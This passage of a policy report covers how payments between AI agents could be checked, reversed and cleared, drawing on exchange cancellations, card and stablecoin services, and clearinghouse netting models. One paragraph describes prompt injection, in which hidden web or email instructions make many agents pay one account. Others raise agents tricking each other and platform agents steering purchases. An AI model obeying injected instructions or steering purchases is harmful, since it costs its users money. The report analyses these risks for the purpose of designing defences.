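The law on finality only prevents anyone from unwinding a payment inside the system, where thousands of later payments may depend on it. Someone who paid by mistake can still sue the recipient for the money, and a court can order a new payment in the other direction.

### The US cancellations of May 2010

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. These prices came from "stub quotes", placeholders entered by market makers (firms that have to offer to buy and sell at all times) who never expected anyone to accept them. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades more than 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the cancellations covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. SEC staff said in the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory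 Committee's *Minutes of May 24, 2010 Meeting* (2010) that almost 70% of the securities were exchange-traded funds.

The cut-off produced arbitrary results. If a share had been worth $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it for $15.90 got the share back, while one who sold for $16.10 lost $23.90. Neither could have known where the cut-off would be. FOW reports that many other trades at badly depressed prices also stood.

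Cancellation could also hurt people who made no mistake. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash and sold them at $38 after the recovery. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader owes 1,000 shares it doesn't have. A trader who fears this has a reason not to buy during the next crash, when the market most needs buyers.

Between 2010 and 2022, US markets moved from cancelling bad trades afterwards to preventing most of them. In September 2010 the exchanges reduced their discretion over cancelling trades and adopted a uniform rule for events that affect many shares at once. In 2013 they added price bands, which block trades too far from recent prices. Since October 2022, they have let trades inside the bands during normal hours stand, with a few exceptions. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed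 Rule Change* (2022) records the exchange's view that the bands now prevent most clearly erroneous trades.

### Nickel on the London Metal Exchange, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled nickel trades that were not errors. On 7 March 2022 the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to about $48,000, and early the next morning it passed $100,000. Later investigation found that several firms, including Tsingshan, a Chinese company that uses nickel, had bet heavily on a fall. They were buying to limit their losses, which drove the price up further.

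The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. Its executives then considered what to do about the trades already made that day. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) sets out the options:

- Keep the trades and collect margin at their prices. Members would have owed $19.75 billion at short notice, and the exchange expected at least five of them to default.
- Keep the trades but collect margin at the previous day's price. LME Clear, the exchange's clearinghouse, would then have held too little collateral.
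- Keep the trades but change their prices. This would have imposed contracts that nobody had agreed to.
- Cancel the trades.

The head of LME Clear feared a "death spiral" in which the clearinghouse would have to buy nickel to close the defaulters' contracts, pushing up the price and causing more defaults. Just after noon, the LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth $12 billion according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*.

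The investment firm Elliott said this cost it about $456 million in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street said it lost about $15 million. Both sued, and lost in November 2023. Only Elliott appealed. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the law required the LME to have a power to cancel trades in exceptional cases, and that the LME did not need a published policy on when to use that power. The LME had not consulted the traders who stood to lose, but the court found that the decision was urgent and that the suspension notice had warned of possible cancellations. Linklaters explains that Elliott's trades counted as property but had been subject to the power to cancel from the start.

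On 29 January 2025 the Supreme Court refused Elliott permission to appeal. Three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review* page.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), however, fined the LME £9,245,900 in March 2025, its first enforcement action against a recognised UK exchange. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes how staff in Hong Kong switched off the price bands for nickel at 4:49 a.m. on 8 March 2022, when the price was $60,000. The price peaked 79 minutes later at $101,365. The exchange had trained these staff to treat the bands as protection against typing errors and faulty programs, so they thought their job was to let intentional trades through. The bands stayed off for more than three hours, and senior managers learned of this only around the next day.

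The LME has pointed out that the FCA did not find that the bands could have prevented the crisis. The LME has since introduced a daily price limit of 15% (Clifford Chance, *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses*, 2025). It also collects weekly reports on large private contracts. It could not see these contracts in 2022, and the FCA considers them the main cause of the price swings.

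The court's ruling and the fine are consistent, but together they are a concern for anyone who has to rely on a hub. The LME's weak controls left the market unprotected, and the LME then cancelled trades that its systems had accepted. English law protects an exchange from claims for damages over its regulatory decisions unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. A hub for agents with the same protection could correct its own failures at its customers' expense. The figure for Elliott's loss is uncertain, because some of the firms that owed money on the trades might not have been able to pay if the trades had stood.

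### The DAO

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, a blockchain with no central operator, reversed a theft by changing their software. The theft was from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June an attacker used a flaw in the program to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. The program's rules locked the money for several weeks, which gave users time to argue about what to do.

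In July most of them adopted a new version of the software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Opponents argued that the fund's code was its contract and that a ledger was worthless if a majority could change it. They kept running the old version, so the ledger split in two, and the attacker kept the ether on theirs, now called Ethereum Classic.

The lock made the rescue much simpler. If the attacker had already sold the ether, taking it back would have meant taking it from buyers who had nothing to do with the theft.

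### One mistaken payment, four firms

Exchanges have a similar advantage. US share trades took three days to settle in 2010, and the LME's nickel trades were not due for three months, so the exchanges were mostly cancelling trades before payment or delivery. Agents may pay at once and spend what they receive within seconds, which would make their transactions harder to reverse.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent (A) pays a haulier (B) €1,000 for a second lorry, although the tables have already left. B pays another haulier (C) €600 to drive it, and C pays a loading crew (D) €300. The lorry and the crew arrive at an empty warehouse. By then, besides these payments, B has spent €300 on the job, C €200 and D €250. The table shows each firm's gain or loss in euros.

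| Remedy | A | B | C | D | Compensation fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1,000 | +100 | +100 | +50 | 0 |
| Reverse only A's payment | 0 | −900 | +100 | +50 | 0 |
| Unwind the whole chain | 0 | −300 | −200 | −250 | 0 |
| Leave the chain alone and compensate A | 0 | +100 | +100 | +50 | −1,000 |
| Unwind the chain and charge A for the others' costs | −750 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The losses in each row total €750, the cost of the wasted work. No remedy can recover that money, so the choice of remedy only determines who loses it. If A had noticed before anyone started work, unwinding the chain would have cost the others only their expected profit. Reversing only A's payment would still have left B €600 short.

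Reversing only A's payment is easiest for the hub but hardest on B, which did nothing wrong. If this happened often, hauliers would wait until the payment was final before hiring anyone, or charge more. Unwinding the whole chain spreads the loss over three blameless firms. Charging A puts the loss on the firm whose agent made the mistake and gives A a reason to use a better agent. But the hub would have to check what B, C and D had spent, and all three would have a reason to exaggerate.

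A hub can reverse payments only between agents connected to it. If D is not connected, C has to return its €600 without getting back the €300 it paid D, and C's loss rises from €200 to €500. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. A company that runs all the agents can act on every one of them. When several organisations share a set of rules, none can act on every agent alone, and open environments have no central authority. A chain of payments is therefore easiest to reverse inside one company, but reversal is least needed there because the company would only be moving money between its own accounts.

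### Rollbacks and moral hazard

Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks" for agents, which would include a means of undoing an action and a way for people to request a reversal. Two users could agree in advance to reverse a deal between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its instructions. Messaging systems could withdraw a malicious message before it spreads from agent to agent.

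According to the paper, sellers would probably resist, because demand would be harder to predict if customers' agents could undo orders at any time. Governments might then have to intervene, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card payments. Reviewing requests would also take a lot of human or AI labour.

Rollbacks could also make people careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a developer knows someone else will undo its agent's mistakes, it has less reason to prevent them, and users have less reason to supervise. Whoever operates the rollbacks then bears the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance by charging premiums and making users bear part of each loss. If A had to bear the first €100 of its €1,000 mistake and 20% of the rest, it would lose €280 and the compensation fund would pay €720. This would also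 discourage fraud. With full compensation, A and B could stage a mistaken payment, claim €1,000 from the fund and split the money.

Money is the easiest thing to return, provided the recipient still has it. A hub can cancel a booking until the lorry leaves, although the haulier may already have turned away another customer. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup. Used computing time can't be recovered, and a lorry that has driven to the wrong city has to make another trip. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can undo physical harm, and suggest preventing it or paying compensation instead. But they think standard procedures for undoing unintended actions could help with leaks, for example. That seems optimistic, because a recipient that deletes a leaked customer list may have kept another copy or already used the names.

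### Waiting before a payment becomes final

A hub could make mistakes easier to reverse by holding the money for a while, much as RAILS keeps its decisions provisional for 24 hours. During that time, the hub could cancel a payment without recovering money from anyone.

The waits add up along a chain. If each payment becomes final after a day, and each firm waits for its own money before paying the next, D has to wait three days. If the firms pay each other sooner, they face the problem shown in the table again.

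Waiting also costs money. In the earlier example of a gateway, ten of 100,000 daily freight payments of €1,800 were mistakes, worth €18,000. Suppose that hauliers borrow to cover the delay, and that their loans cost 6 percentage points more than the held money earns. A one-day wait on every payment would then cost about €29,600 a day, more than the mistakes. It makes more sense to delay only risky payments, such as a large one to a new supplier. A hub could shorten the wait for a haulier with a long record.

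Some agent payments leave no time for this. Once the data firm has taken an x402 payment of €2 and delivered the road report, cancelling the payment would let the buyer keep the report for free.

### How much discretion a hub should have

In The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*, Elliott's spokesperson says the LME judgment "raises fundamental questions" for people who trade on other UK exchanges. If a hub can cancel any transaction later, a firm that has passed the money on remains at risk. The hub may also have its own interests to protect. LME Clear guaranteed the nickel trades and has the same parent company as the exchange. Members worried about margin calls had telephoned the LME's chief executive that morning, and at least one urged cancellation. Elliott also said an internal report, which the LME disclosed late, described possible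 conflicts of interest, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. The Court of Appeal nevertheless found that the LME had acted for the market as a whole.

The argument for cancellation is that one slip should not ruin a firm and hand a windfall to its counterparty. This is convincing for obvious errors, but cancelling those doesn't require much discretion. The US rules deal with them through published percentages and short deadlines. The LME also had a separate rule for mistakes, which required it to follow a published policy when cancelling a trade against the other side's wishes.

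The nickel case supports a different argument, that a guarantor may need an emergency power to prevent a chain of defaults. The Court of Appeal thought it difficult, and perhaps undesirable, to define exceptional circumstances in advance. This argument is a serious one for a hub that guarantees payments. A hub that only checks and forwards payments has much less need for such a power, because it has no margin calls to make and no defaulters' contracts to close. It could halt new payments in an emergency and leave completed ones in place.

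Obvious errors are harder to define for agents' transactions than for share trades, because a custom freight job has no last price to compare it with. The signed authorisation could take the place of that price. Payments within its limits would stand, as share trades inside the price bands now do in the United States, and payments outside them would count as errors. The haulier might not be able to see those limits, so it would be fairer to let it keep the money and make the gateway's operator, which let the payment through, compensate the furniture maker.

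The test for cancelling transactions might need to be stricter when a fault affects thousands of agents at once. When FINRA reviews sudden price moves in five to nineteen securities, the cut-off for cancelling a trade is 10%. With twenty or more it rises to 30%, because so many trades may be affected that traders need to know immediately which ones stand. If ten thousand freight agents misread the same road closure, a hub might likewise have to cancel only the most extreme bookings, even though many of the others were also mistakes.

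## Payment networks and platforms that already sit between agents

An agent that pays by card already goes through a hub, the card network, although no law requires it to. The network checks payments, passes them between banks and sets the rules for disputes. Since 2025, Visa and Mastercard have adapted these services for AI agents, and OpenAI, Google and Coinbase have built other ways for agents to pay. Measured demand for all of these payment methods is still low.

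### A card purchase, step by step

Suppose the user who needs a 100-watt laptop charger tells a shopping agent to spend up to $60 on one. Visa has a service for such purchases called Visa Intelligent Commerce, which it is still rolling out. A purchase works roughly like this:

1. The agent's maker registers with Visa, so that Visa can recognise the agent's signature. Visa has to approve the maker's system at two test stages before it can handle real cards.
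2. The user enters the card details once. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute that only this agent can use. The user's bank may ask for proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. The user also sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on their phone or computer.
3. The user approves the instruction with the passkey.
4. The agent visits a shop's website and signs its request. Under *Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol**, the shop verifies the signature with the agent's public key.
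5. The agent finds a charger for $45 and asks Visa for payment details that are valid only for that amount at that shop. Visa compares the request with the user's instruction.
6. The agent enters the details at the checkout, and the shop's bank sends a payment request through Visa's network. Visa compares it with the agent's request in step 5, and the user's bank approves or refuses it.
7. The banks settle their net balances through Visa, usually within a day or two.
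8. If something goes wrong, the user can ask their bank for a chargeback.

The shop can refuse at step 4, Visa at step 5 and the user's bank at step 6. If the passkey setup fails, the agent cannot buy anything for that user unless Visa has approved an exception. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 2026 discussion in which participants asked what should happen if a user sets a limit of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. Under Visa's procedure, the purchase fairly clearly should not go ahead, because the request would not match the instruction.

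Banks may also refuse legitimate payments. The participants pointed out that fraud systems treat automated behaviour as a warning sign, but in these transactions the legitimate buyer is a program. They knew of no satisfactory solution.

Visa sees more of the purchase than in an ordinary card payment, because it receives the user's instruction. The encrypted file can hold up to 512,000 bytes, enough to specify a 100-watt charger. But the payment request in step 6 normally contains the shop and the amount, not the items, so it would look the same if the agent bought a 65-watt charger instead. Visa says the agent also sends information to help with disputes, but this is the agent's own account. Even matching the shop can be difficult, because the agent and the shop's bank may identify it differently, and Visa acknowledges that it needs a way to link the two.

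Ordinary card rules determine who bears the loss. They work reasonably well when a token is stolen or a parcel never arrives, but not when an agent buys the wrong charger. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, points out that Visa requires instructions from the cardholder and order confirmations that last 120 days, but that neither shows how the agent interpreted the request.

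Mastercard's answer to this problem is Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity and instructions to the outcome. It could prove that the user asked for 100 watts. But when *Fortune* asked who would pay if an agent exceeded its instructions, Mastercard only pointed back to the record, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). The question could affect many people, since Visa already handled a record 106 million disputes in 2025 (Constantine Cannon, *Payments News Update April 10*, 2026).

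### Mastercard's service for payments between agents

Mastercard Agent Pay, introduced in 2025, also requires agents to register before they can pay. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced a second service, Agent Pay for Machines, for payments between agents, including payments of a fraction of a cent. In one of Mastercard's examples, a logistics agent pays for freight, reserves a loading bay, buys temperature data and settles warehouse fees during a single delivery.

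For the tables, the furniture maker would approve a plan and set a spending limit, say €100 for data. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain) records the authorisation. The agent then pays suppliers with signed vouchers, which they can check without waiting for the blockchain. Suppliers later add up their vouchers and submit them for settlement, according to Mastercard, which guarantees the settlement. They can take ordinary money or stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

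Of these services, Mastercard's comes closest to a clearinghouse. Between the voucher and the payout, the furniture maker owes the data firm money, and the data firm relies on Mastercard's guarantee instead of the furniture maker's solvency. But the service adds up vouchers without netting them, so two firms that owe each other money would still make two payments.

Like payments at a gateway, vouchers need a shared running total, or money set aside for each supplier. Otherwise an agent with a €100 limit could give two data firms €60 each in vouchers, and the guarantor might have to cover the extra €20.

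Mastercard does not explain in its announcement what backs the guarantee, whereas a clearinghouse has margin and a default fund to back its own. Mastercard's guarantee also covers payment but not performance. A data firm that reported a closed road as open would presumably still get its €2, and the furniture maker would have to pursue the firm separately.

### Checkouts run by OpenAI and Google

The company that provides a shopping agent can see much more of the task than a card network. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol with Stripe's backing, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*. OpenAI had access to the conversation, including any product requirements the customer mentioned, such as wattage. It passed the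 order to the shop, which could decline it. The shop charged the customer, delivered the goods and handled returns, so it bore most of the same losses as in any other online sale.

Clifford Chance reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the pilot by June 2026. However, Digital Watch's *Visa expands AI and stablecoin tools for programmable commerce* (2026) reports a partnership in which OpenAI will provide the conversation and Visa will provide the payment system, within limits that users set.

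Google's checkout, which uses the Universal Commerce Protocol, lets people buy within Google's search pages and Gemini assistant. Google sees the search and the basket, while the retailer remains the seller and can refuse an order. AP2 is a set of rules rather than a company between buyer and retailer. Whoever applies the rules does the checking, and the rules don't specify who pays for an agent's mistake.

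Participants in the roundtable doubted that an agent from a large technology company would always act in the customer's interest. A platform that both supplies the agent and runs the checkout could steer purchases towards shops that benefit it, and the payment network would not detect it.

Even these platforms can't see all of a job that involves more than one of them. If the furniture maker used Google's agent and the haulier used OpenAI's, each company would see its own customer's side of the negotiation, and a card network would see only the €1,800 payment.

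### x402 and its facilitators

An agent that needs one road report can't wait for its company to open an account and sign a contract with the data firm, and giving the agent an unrestricted company card would be reckless. **Agent-to-Agent Finance** presents these problems as the main reason for protocols such as x402, which let an agent pay for a single request with a stablecoin.

The data firm can pass the agent's signed payment to a facilitator, a company such as Coinbase that checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator sees the two digital wallets, the amount, and often the web address that the agent is paying for, but not the job behind the request. If the facilitator refuses to process the payment, the data firm can try another one or submit the payment itself.

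x402 has no chargeback, so if the report is wrong, the furniture maker bears the loss unless it can persuade the data firm to send the money back. This hardly matters for €2, but it would be a serious drawback for the €1,800 freight job.

### How much agents buy

*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa was still seeing few agent transactions in October 2026, although Visa thought purchases between businesses showed promise. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), but the number of partners does not show how much their agents buy. Visa has completed live purchases with European banks, but each was tied to a passkey and an explicit instruction from the user, so they are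 not evidence that people let agents buy unsupervised.

The largest reported transaction count is x402's, at more than 150 million by June 2026. Its volume had fallen considerably by then, and the opening presentation at the roundtable questioned whether incentives had produced the early numbers. In October 2025, for example, speculators used x402 to buy a new token called PING, and each purchase counted as a transaction. The total does not separate these trades from purchases of data or computing time, so the share of real commerce is unknown.

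The number of transactions is also a poor measure of their total value. At one cent each, 150 million payments would come to only $1.5 million.

Surveys differ widely on whether shoppers would let AI agents buy for them. In research commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain would let an AI assistant buy under conditions set in advance without asking for approval, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) reports a survey with another payments company, Worldpay, in which 45% of consumers were comfortable letting agents complete purchases, though 95% had at least one concern. The second survey's question did not rule out a final approval by the shopper, which may explain much of the gap. Neither survey covered businesses,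 whose agents would make the freight and data purchases.

### Compared with a clearinghouse

The table compares the services with a derivatives clearinghouse on the eight functions of a hub.

| Function | Clearinghouse | Visa and Mastercard | OpenAI and Google checkouts | x402 with a stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | members | agents, cardholders and shops | their own users and participating shops | wallets, but not always their owners |
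| Check before acting | members' margin and limits | amount, shop and user's approval | basket, price and user's approval | signature and available money |
| Record | cleared trades | payments and instructions | conversations and orders | payments, on a public ledger |
| Net | between members | between banks | no | no |
| Guarantee | both sides of a trade | settlement between banks, and payouts in Agent Pay for Machines | no | no, though the seller can insist on payment first |
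| Judge performance | seldom necessary | only in disputes | mostly left to the shop | no |
| Reverse | in exceptional cases | chargebacks | refunds from the shop | only if the recipient agrees |
| Halt | can suspend a member | can block a token or an agent | can cut off an agent or a shop | issuer can often freeze a wallet |

Card networks already do some of a clearinghouse's work. If a bank fails before it has settled, Visa compensates the other banks for what the failed bank owed them, and it can demand collateral from banks that it considers risky. But these debts last only a few days, and the guarantee protects banks rather than, for example, a furniture maker whose haulier never turns up.

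**Agent-to-Agent Finance**, by Hui Gong of University College London, argues that agent payments should count as financial market infrastructure, the category that includes clearinghouses. Existing systems check whether an account may pay, which is not enough when one company account serves several agents with different limits, or when one agent works for several companies. Gong proposes an "evidence envelope" for each payment, which would hold the authorisation, budget, quote, payment and delivery receipt together. Auditors could then trace a €2 payment, for example, back to the freight job it was made for. No common standard for such a record exists yet.

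Some roundtable participants wanted to borrow more directly from clearing. For large transactions, they suggested insurance and a deposit that the agent's side could lose, similar to what clearing systems already require. For small transactions, they would rely on openness about who is dealing with whom.

Card networks differ from a clearinghouse mainly in what they are responsible for. The Bank of England, for example, already oversees Visa Europe and Mastercard as payment systems, so it is concerned with whether payments go through. But no supervisor has made either company responsible for the stability of the agents that use it. If ten thousand freight agents misread the same road closure and booked the same unnecessary detour, a card network might be the first to see the pattern, because it sees payments from many firms. But its systems look for fraud, and the bookings would be genuine.

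An attack could have a similar effect. The roundtable discussed prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that an agent reads. A hidden instruction could make thousands of similar agents send money to the same account within seconds, whereas a phishing email tricks one person at a time. A network's fraud controls would help if the network could tell the attack from a sudden rush of ordinary orders.

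### Whether stablecoins avoid intermediaries

One view is that agents can avoid all these companies by paying with stablecoins. A program can create a wallet without a bank's permission, and participants in the roundtable noted that millions of wallets can appear within seconds. They also observed that companies are building much of the infrastructure for machine payments outside existing payment regulation. If Visa refused to register an agent, the agent could still buy data from any seller that accepts stablecoins.

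The opposing view is that stablecoins replace one set of intermediaries with another. The issuer holds the money behind the token, and the issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze a wallet. Most sellers rely on a facilitator. The agent usually runs on someone else's model and cloud service. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that UK financial firms named.

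The card companies are also moving into stablecoins. In June Mastercard (2026) announced plans to let banks settle card payments in regulated stablecoins. It has agreed to buy the stablecoin company BVNK for $1.8 billion, according to Digital Transactions (2026). Coinbase, which started x402, and Tempo, which helped create the Machine Payments Protocol, support Agent Pay for Machines.

The second view has more evidence behind it, but the new intermediaries are not equally powerful. A data firm can replace its facilitator fairly easily, but not the issuer of the token its customers hold. If the issuer freezes the firm's wallet, the firm can't spend the money in it. The issuer is therefore the more natural place for a supervisor to intervene, although it knows even less about the freight job than Visa does.

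Avoiding registration also has drawbacks. Blockchain developers have tried to provide open registries of agents through a standard called ERC-8004, but studies that Gong cites found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them. Shops can learn little about an agent from its listing in a registry that anyone can join, whereas Visa's registry is useful to them because Visa turns some applicants away. Participants in the roundtable also warned that the law may not recognise a payment between two wallets if neither belongs to a legal person. A court might then be unable to connect the payment to anyone, even though the blockchain shows it as completed.

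### What regulators had said by late 2026

Regulators have mostly produced plans, research and voluntary guidance on agent payments. For example, the Financial Stability Board's practices of October 2026 address financial institutions that use AI but do not address the market where agents transact.

Britain has gone somewhat further. According to Clifford Chance, the Treasury has signalled that its planned reform of payment regulation will cover agents, and participants expected guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority. The Authority also lets firms test services with real customers and real money. The Bank of England used to regard open blockchains as incompatible with central governance and settlement finality, but the participants thought it was now asking whether a regulated firm using one can meet the requirements. The Bank was also moving towards a cap on how much of a systemically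 important stablecoin an issuer may create.

Existing law may already cover part of the chain. UK rules require a licence to start payments from a customer's bank account, and roundtable participants thought an agent's operator would need one or have to work through a firm that has one. Choosing the product would not normally need a licence, so an agent could pick the wrong haulier and financial regulation would apply only to the payment.

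Private rules have come sooner. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) describes a framework for automated buying and selling that Visa released on 18 April 2026. Participants in the roundtable expected the industry to develop a certificate that agents would need before most shops accepted them, much as shops that take cards already have to follow a common security standard. Such a certificate could become a routing requirement in practice, and companies, not a legislature, would decide what it covers.

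The roundtable also raised the concern that regulators can reach only financial firms. Banks and payment companies would then bear most of the cost of compliance, rather than the companies that write the protocols and build the agents. A routing requirement that treated only payment firms as hubs would have the same gap. Supervisors could trace the €2 payment for the road report but would have no authority over the agent that misread the report.

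## One hub, several hubs or linked hubs

A furniture maker's agents might pay for freight by card, for road data in stablecoins and for timber by bank transfer. None of these three payment systems has a record of all the company's spending. A routing requirement could allow separate hubs like these, require a single hub, or make the hubs share information. Economists have studied a similar choice for clearinghouses since 2009, mainly by calculating how much netting each arrangement allows.

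### When clearing one kind of contract backfires

Suppose bank B owes bank A $100 million on credit default swaps, and A owes B $150 million on interest-rate swaps. If they net the two, A owes B $50 million. If a clearinghouse takes over only the credit default swaps, it owes A the $100 million, but A still owes B the full $150 million, so B stands to lose three times as much if A fails. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) uses this example to show that a clearinghouse improves netting among many dealers but disrupts netting between each pair.

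Their model shows which effect is larger. It has N dealers, each of which trades K kinds of contract with every other dealer. For each pair and each kind of contract, the sum one dealer will owe the other on a future day is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so a dealer is as likely to owe money as to be owed it. The sums are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ, which measures their typical size. A dealer's exposure is what it would lose if its partners failed, before counting any collateral.

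1. Add up the K sums between two dealers. Some of them cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is σ√K, not σK.
2. Count only the cases in which the partner owes money, and treat the others as zero. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average is then the standard deviation divided by √(2π). The expected exposure to one partner is therefore σ√(K/2π).
3. Multiply by the number of partners, N − 1.
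4. Let a clearinghouse take over one kind of contract. Only K − 1 kinds remain to net with each partner, and the dealer has a new exposure to the clearinghouse, which nets N − 1 sums.

This gives two formulas:

exposure without a clearinghouse = (N − 1) × σ√(K/2π)

exposure with one kind cleared = (N − 1) × σ√((K − 1)/2π) + σ√((N − 1)/2π)

The table shows the results for four kinds of contract.

| Expected exposure per dealer | 10 dealers | 20 dealers |
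|---|---|---|
| Without a clearinghouse | 7.18σ | 15.16σ |
| With one kind cleared: to other dealers | 6.22σ | 13.13σ |
| With one kind cleared: to the clearinghouse | 1.20σ | 1.74σ |
| With one kind cleared: total | 7.42σ | 14.87σ |

Clearing raises exposure by about 3% with ten dealers and lowers it by about 2% with twenty. The reduction in exposure to other dealers grows in proportion to the number of partners, while the exposure to the clearinghouse grows only with the square root of that number. Combining the formulas shows that clearing one kind of contract reduces exposure only if:

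K < N² / (4(N − 1))

This works out to about four dealers per kind of contract. Two kinds require at least 7 dealers, and four kinds require at least 15.

Duffie and Zhu also let some kinds of contract be larger than others. In early 2009, eight big dealers were working with the exchange group ICE to clear credit default swaps. Clearing these swaps among eight dealers would reduce exposure only if each dealer's expected exposure on them was at least 88% of its exposure on everything else. Data from June 2008 suggested the ratio was about 32%. At that ratio, the draft gives a break-even point of about 36 dealers, though its formula gives slightly more than 40.

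### Dividing contracts among clearinghouses

In the version published in 2011, Duffie and Zhu add that exposure is always higher when different kinds of contract are cleared in separate clearinghouses than when they are cleared in one. If the ten dealers clear two of their four kinds of contract, then by the same method, expected exposure falls from 7.18σ to 6.77σ with one clearinghouse for both kinds, but rises to 7.47σ with a separate clearinghouse for each.

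The reason is simple. If *x* and *y* are what a dealer is owed on the two kinds of contract, with a minus sign for anything it owes, then:

max(*x* + *y*, 0) ≤ max(*x*, 0) + max(*y*, 0)

If a dealer is owed 5 on one kind of contract and owes 3 on the other, it has 2 at risk in a joint clearinghouse and 5 in separate ones. Whatever the amounts, a joint clearinghouse never puts more at risk than separate ones, so this result doesn't depend on exposures being normally distributed or independent.

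The 2009 draft reaches a similar conclusion about dividing dealers into groups. In its model, if a single clearinghouse for all dealers reduces exposure, two clearinghouses that each serve half the dealers never reduce it by more. The question mattered at the time because European regulators wanted their own clearinghouse for credit default swaps.

### What changes with more realistic assumptions

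The threshold for the number of dealers is much less robust. *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives* (Cont and Kokholm, 2013) recalculates it using market data from June 2010. Under Duffie and Zhu's assumptions, a clearinghouse for one class of derivatives would need an unrealistic 461 members to reduce exposure. If the cleared contracts are three times as risky per dollar as the others, 54 members are enough. Adding a 10% correlation between the different classes of contract reduces the number to 17.

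If the correlation is positive, a dealer that is owed money on one kind of contract is more likely to be owed money by the same partner on another. The two sums add up instead of cancelling, so the dealer loses less of the benefit of offsetting when a clearinghouse separates them. Cont and Kokholm conclude that, under realistic assumptions, clearing reduces exposure between dealers. But the correlation could also be negative. Duffie and Zhu point out that dealers may deliberately offset their existing trades with a partner, especially one in trouble. Clearing one kind of contract would then do more harm, because it would separate trades that offset each other.

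Another assumption is that every dealer trades with every other, but in real markets a few large firms have most of the connections. *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?* (Garratt and Zimmerman, 2015) models a network in which new firms tend to connect to firms that already have many partners. The average firm has only about four partners, so a clearinghouse has few debts to net for it. Clearing one kind of contract raises average exposure in this network, whatever its size, unless the firms trade only that kind. In large networks, clearing also makes exposures less variable, so cautious firms might still prefer it.

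Garratt and Zimmerman also model a network with a well-connected core and a sparse periphery. If one firm in ten is in the core, and each core firm has a one in ten chance of a link to any given peripheral firm, centrally clearing one kind of contract cannot reduce average exposure in a network of 93 firms or fewer. In a network of 29 or fewer, it also makes exposures more variable.

These models treat a dollar owed by a clearinghouse as no safer than a dollar owed by a dealer. This understates the benefit of clearing if the clearinghouse is less likely to fail, but its failure would also do more damage. The models also don't determine how much cash firms need from day to day. *Efficiency of central clearing under liquidity stress* (Bardoscia, Caccioli and Gao, 2022) finds that the collateral firms need for daily margin payments is not necessarily lowest when they clear everything.

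### The same swap at two prices

Market prices provide more direct evidence that splitting clearing is costly. Firms can clear the same dollar interest-rate swap at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) or at LCH in London. US banks that have issued fixed-rate mortgages often want to pay a fixed rate on a swap, and they clear in Chicago. Many investors who want to receive that rate clear in London. A dealer that trades with both has no overall position, but it has to post margin at both clearinghouses because neither counts the dealer's position at the other.

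Dealers pass this cost on to their customers. Benos, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Cost of Clearing Fragmentation*, find that between 2014 and 2016 the fixed rate was 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points higher at CME than at LCH. On a $100 million swap, a gap of 0.02 percentage points is $20,000 a year. They estimate that the gap cost sellers at LCH about $80 million a day across the whole market. The cost to the economy was probably smaller, because some of the sellers' losses went to dealers as income.

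The data support the explanation. The gap was wider when dealers had posted more collateral and when the market thought dealers were more likely to default. It was narrower when more of the trading came from banks that could choose where to clear. In summer 2019, when US interest rates began to fall and fewer US banks needed this protection, the gap turned negative. Benos and colleagues accept that local clearinghouses have benefits, such as closer supervision, but consider the cost significant.

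### Links between clearinghouses

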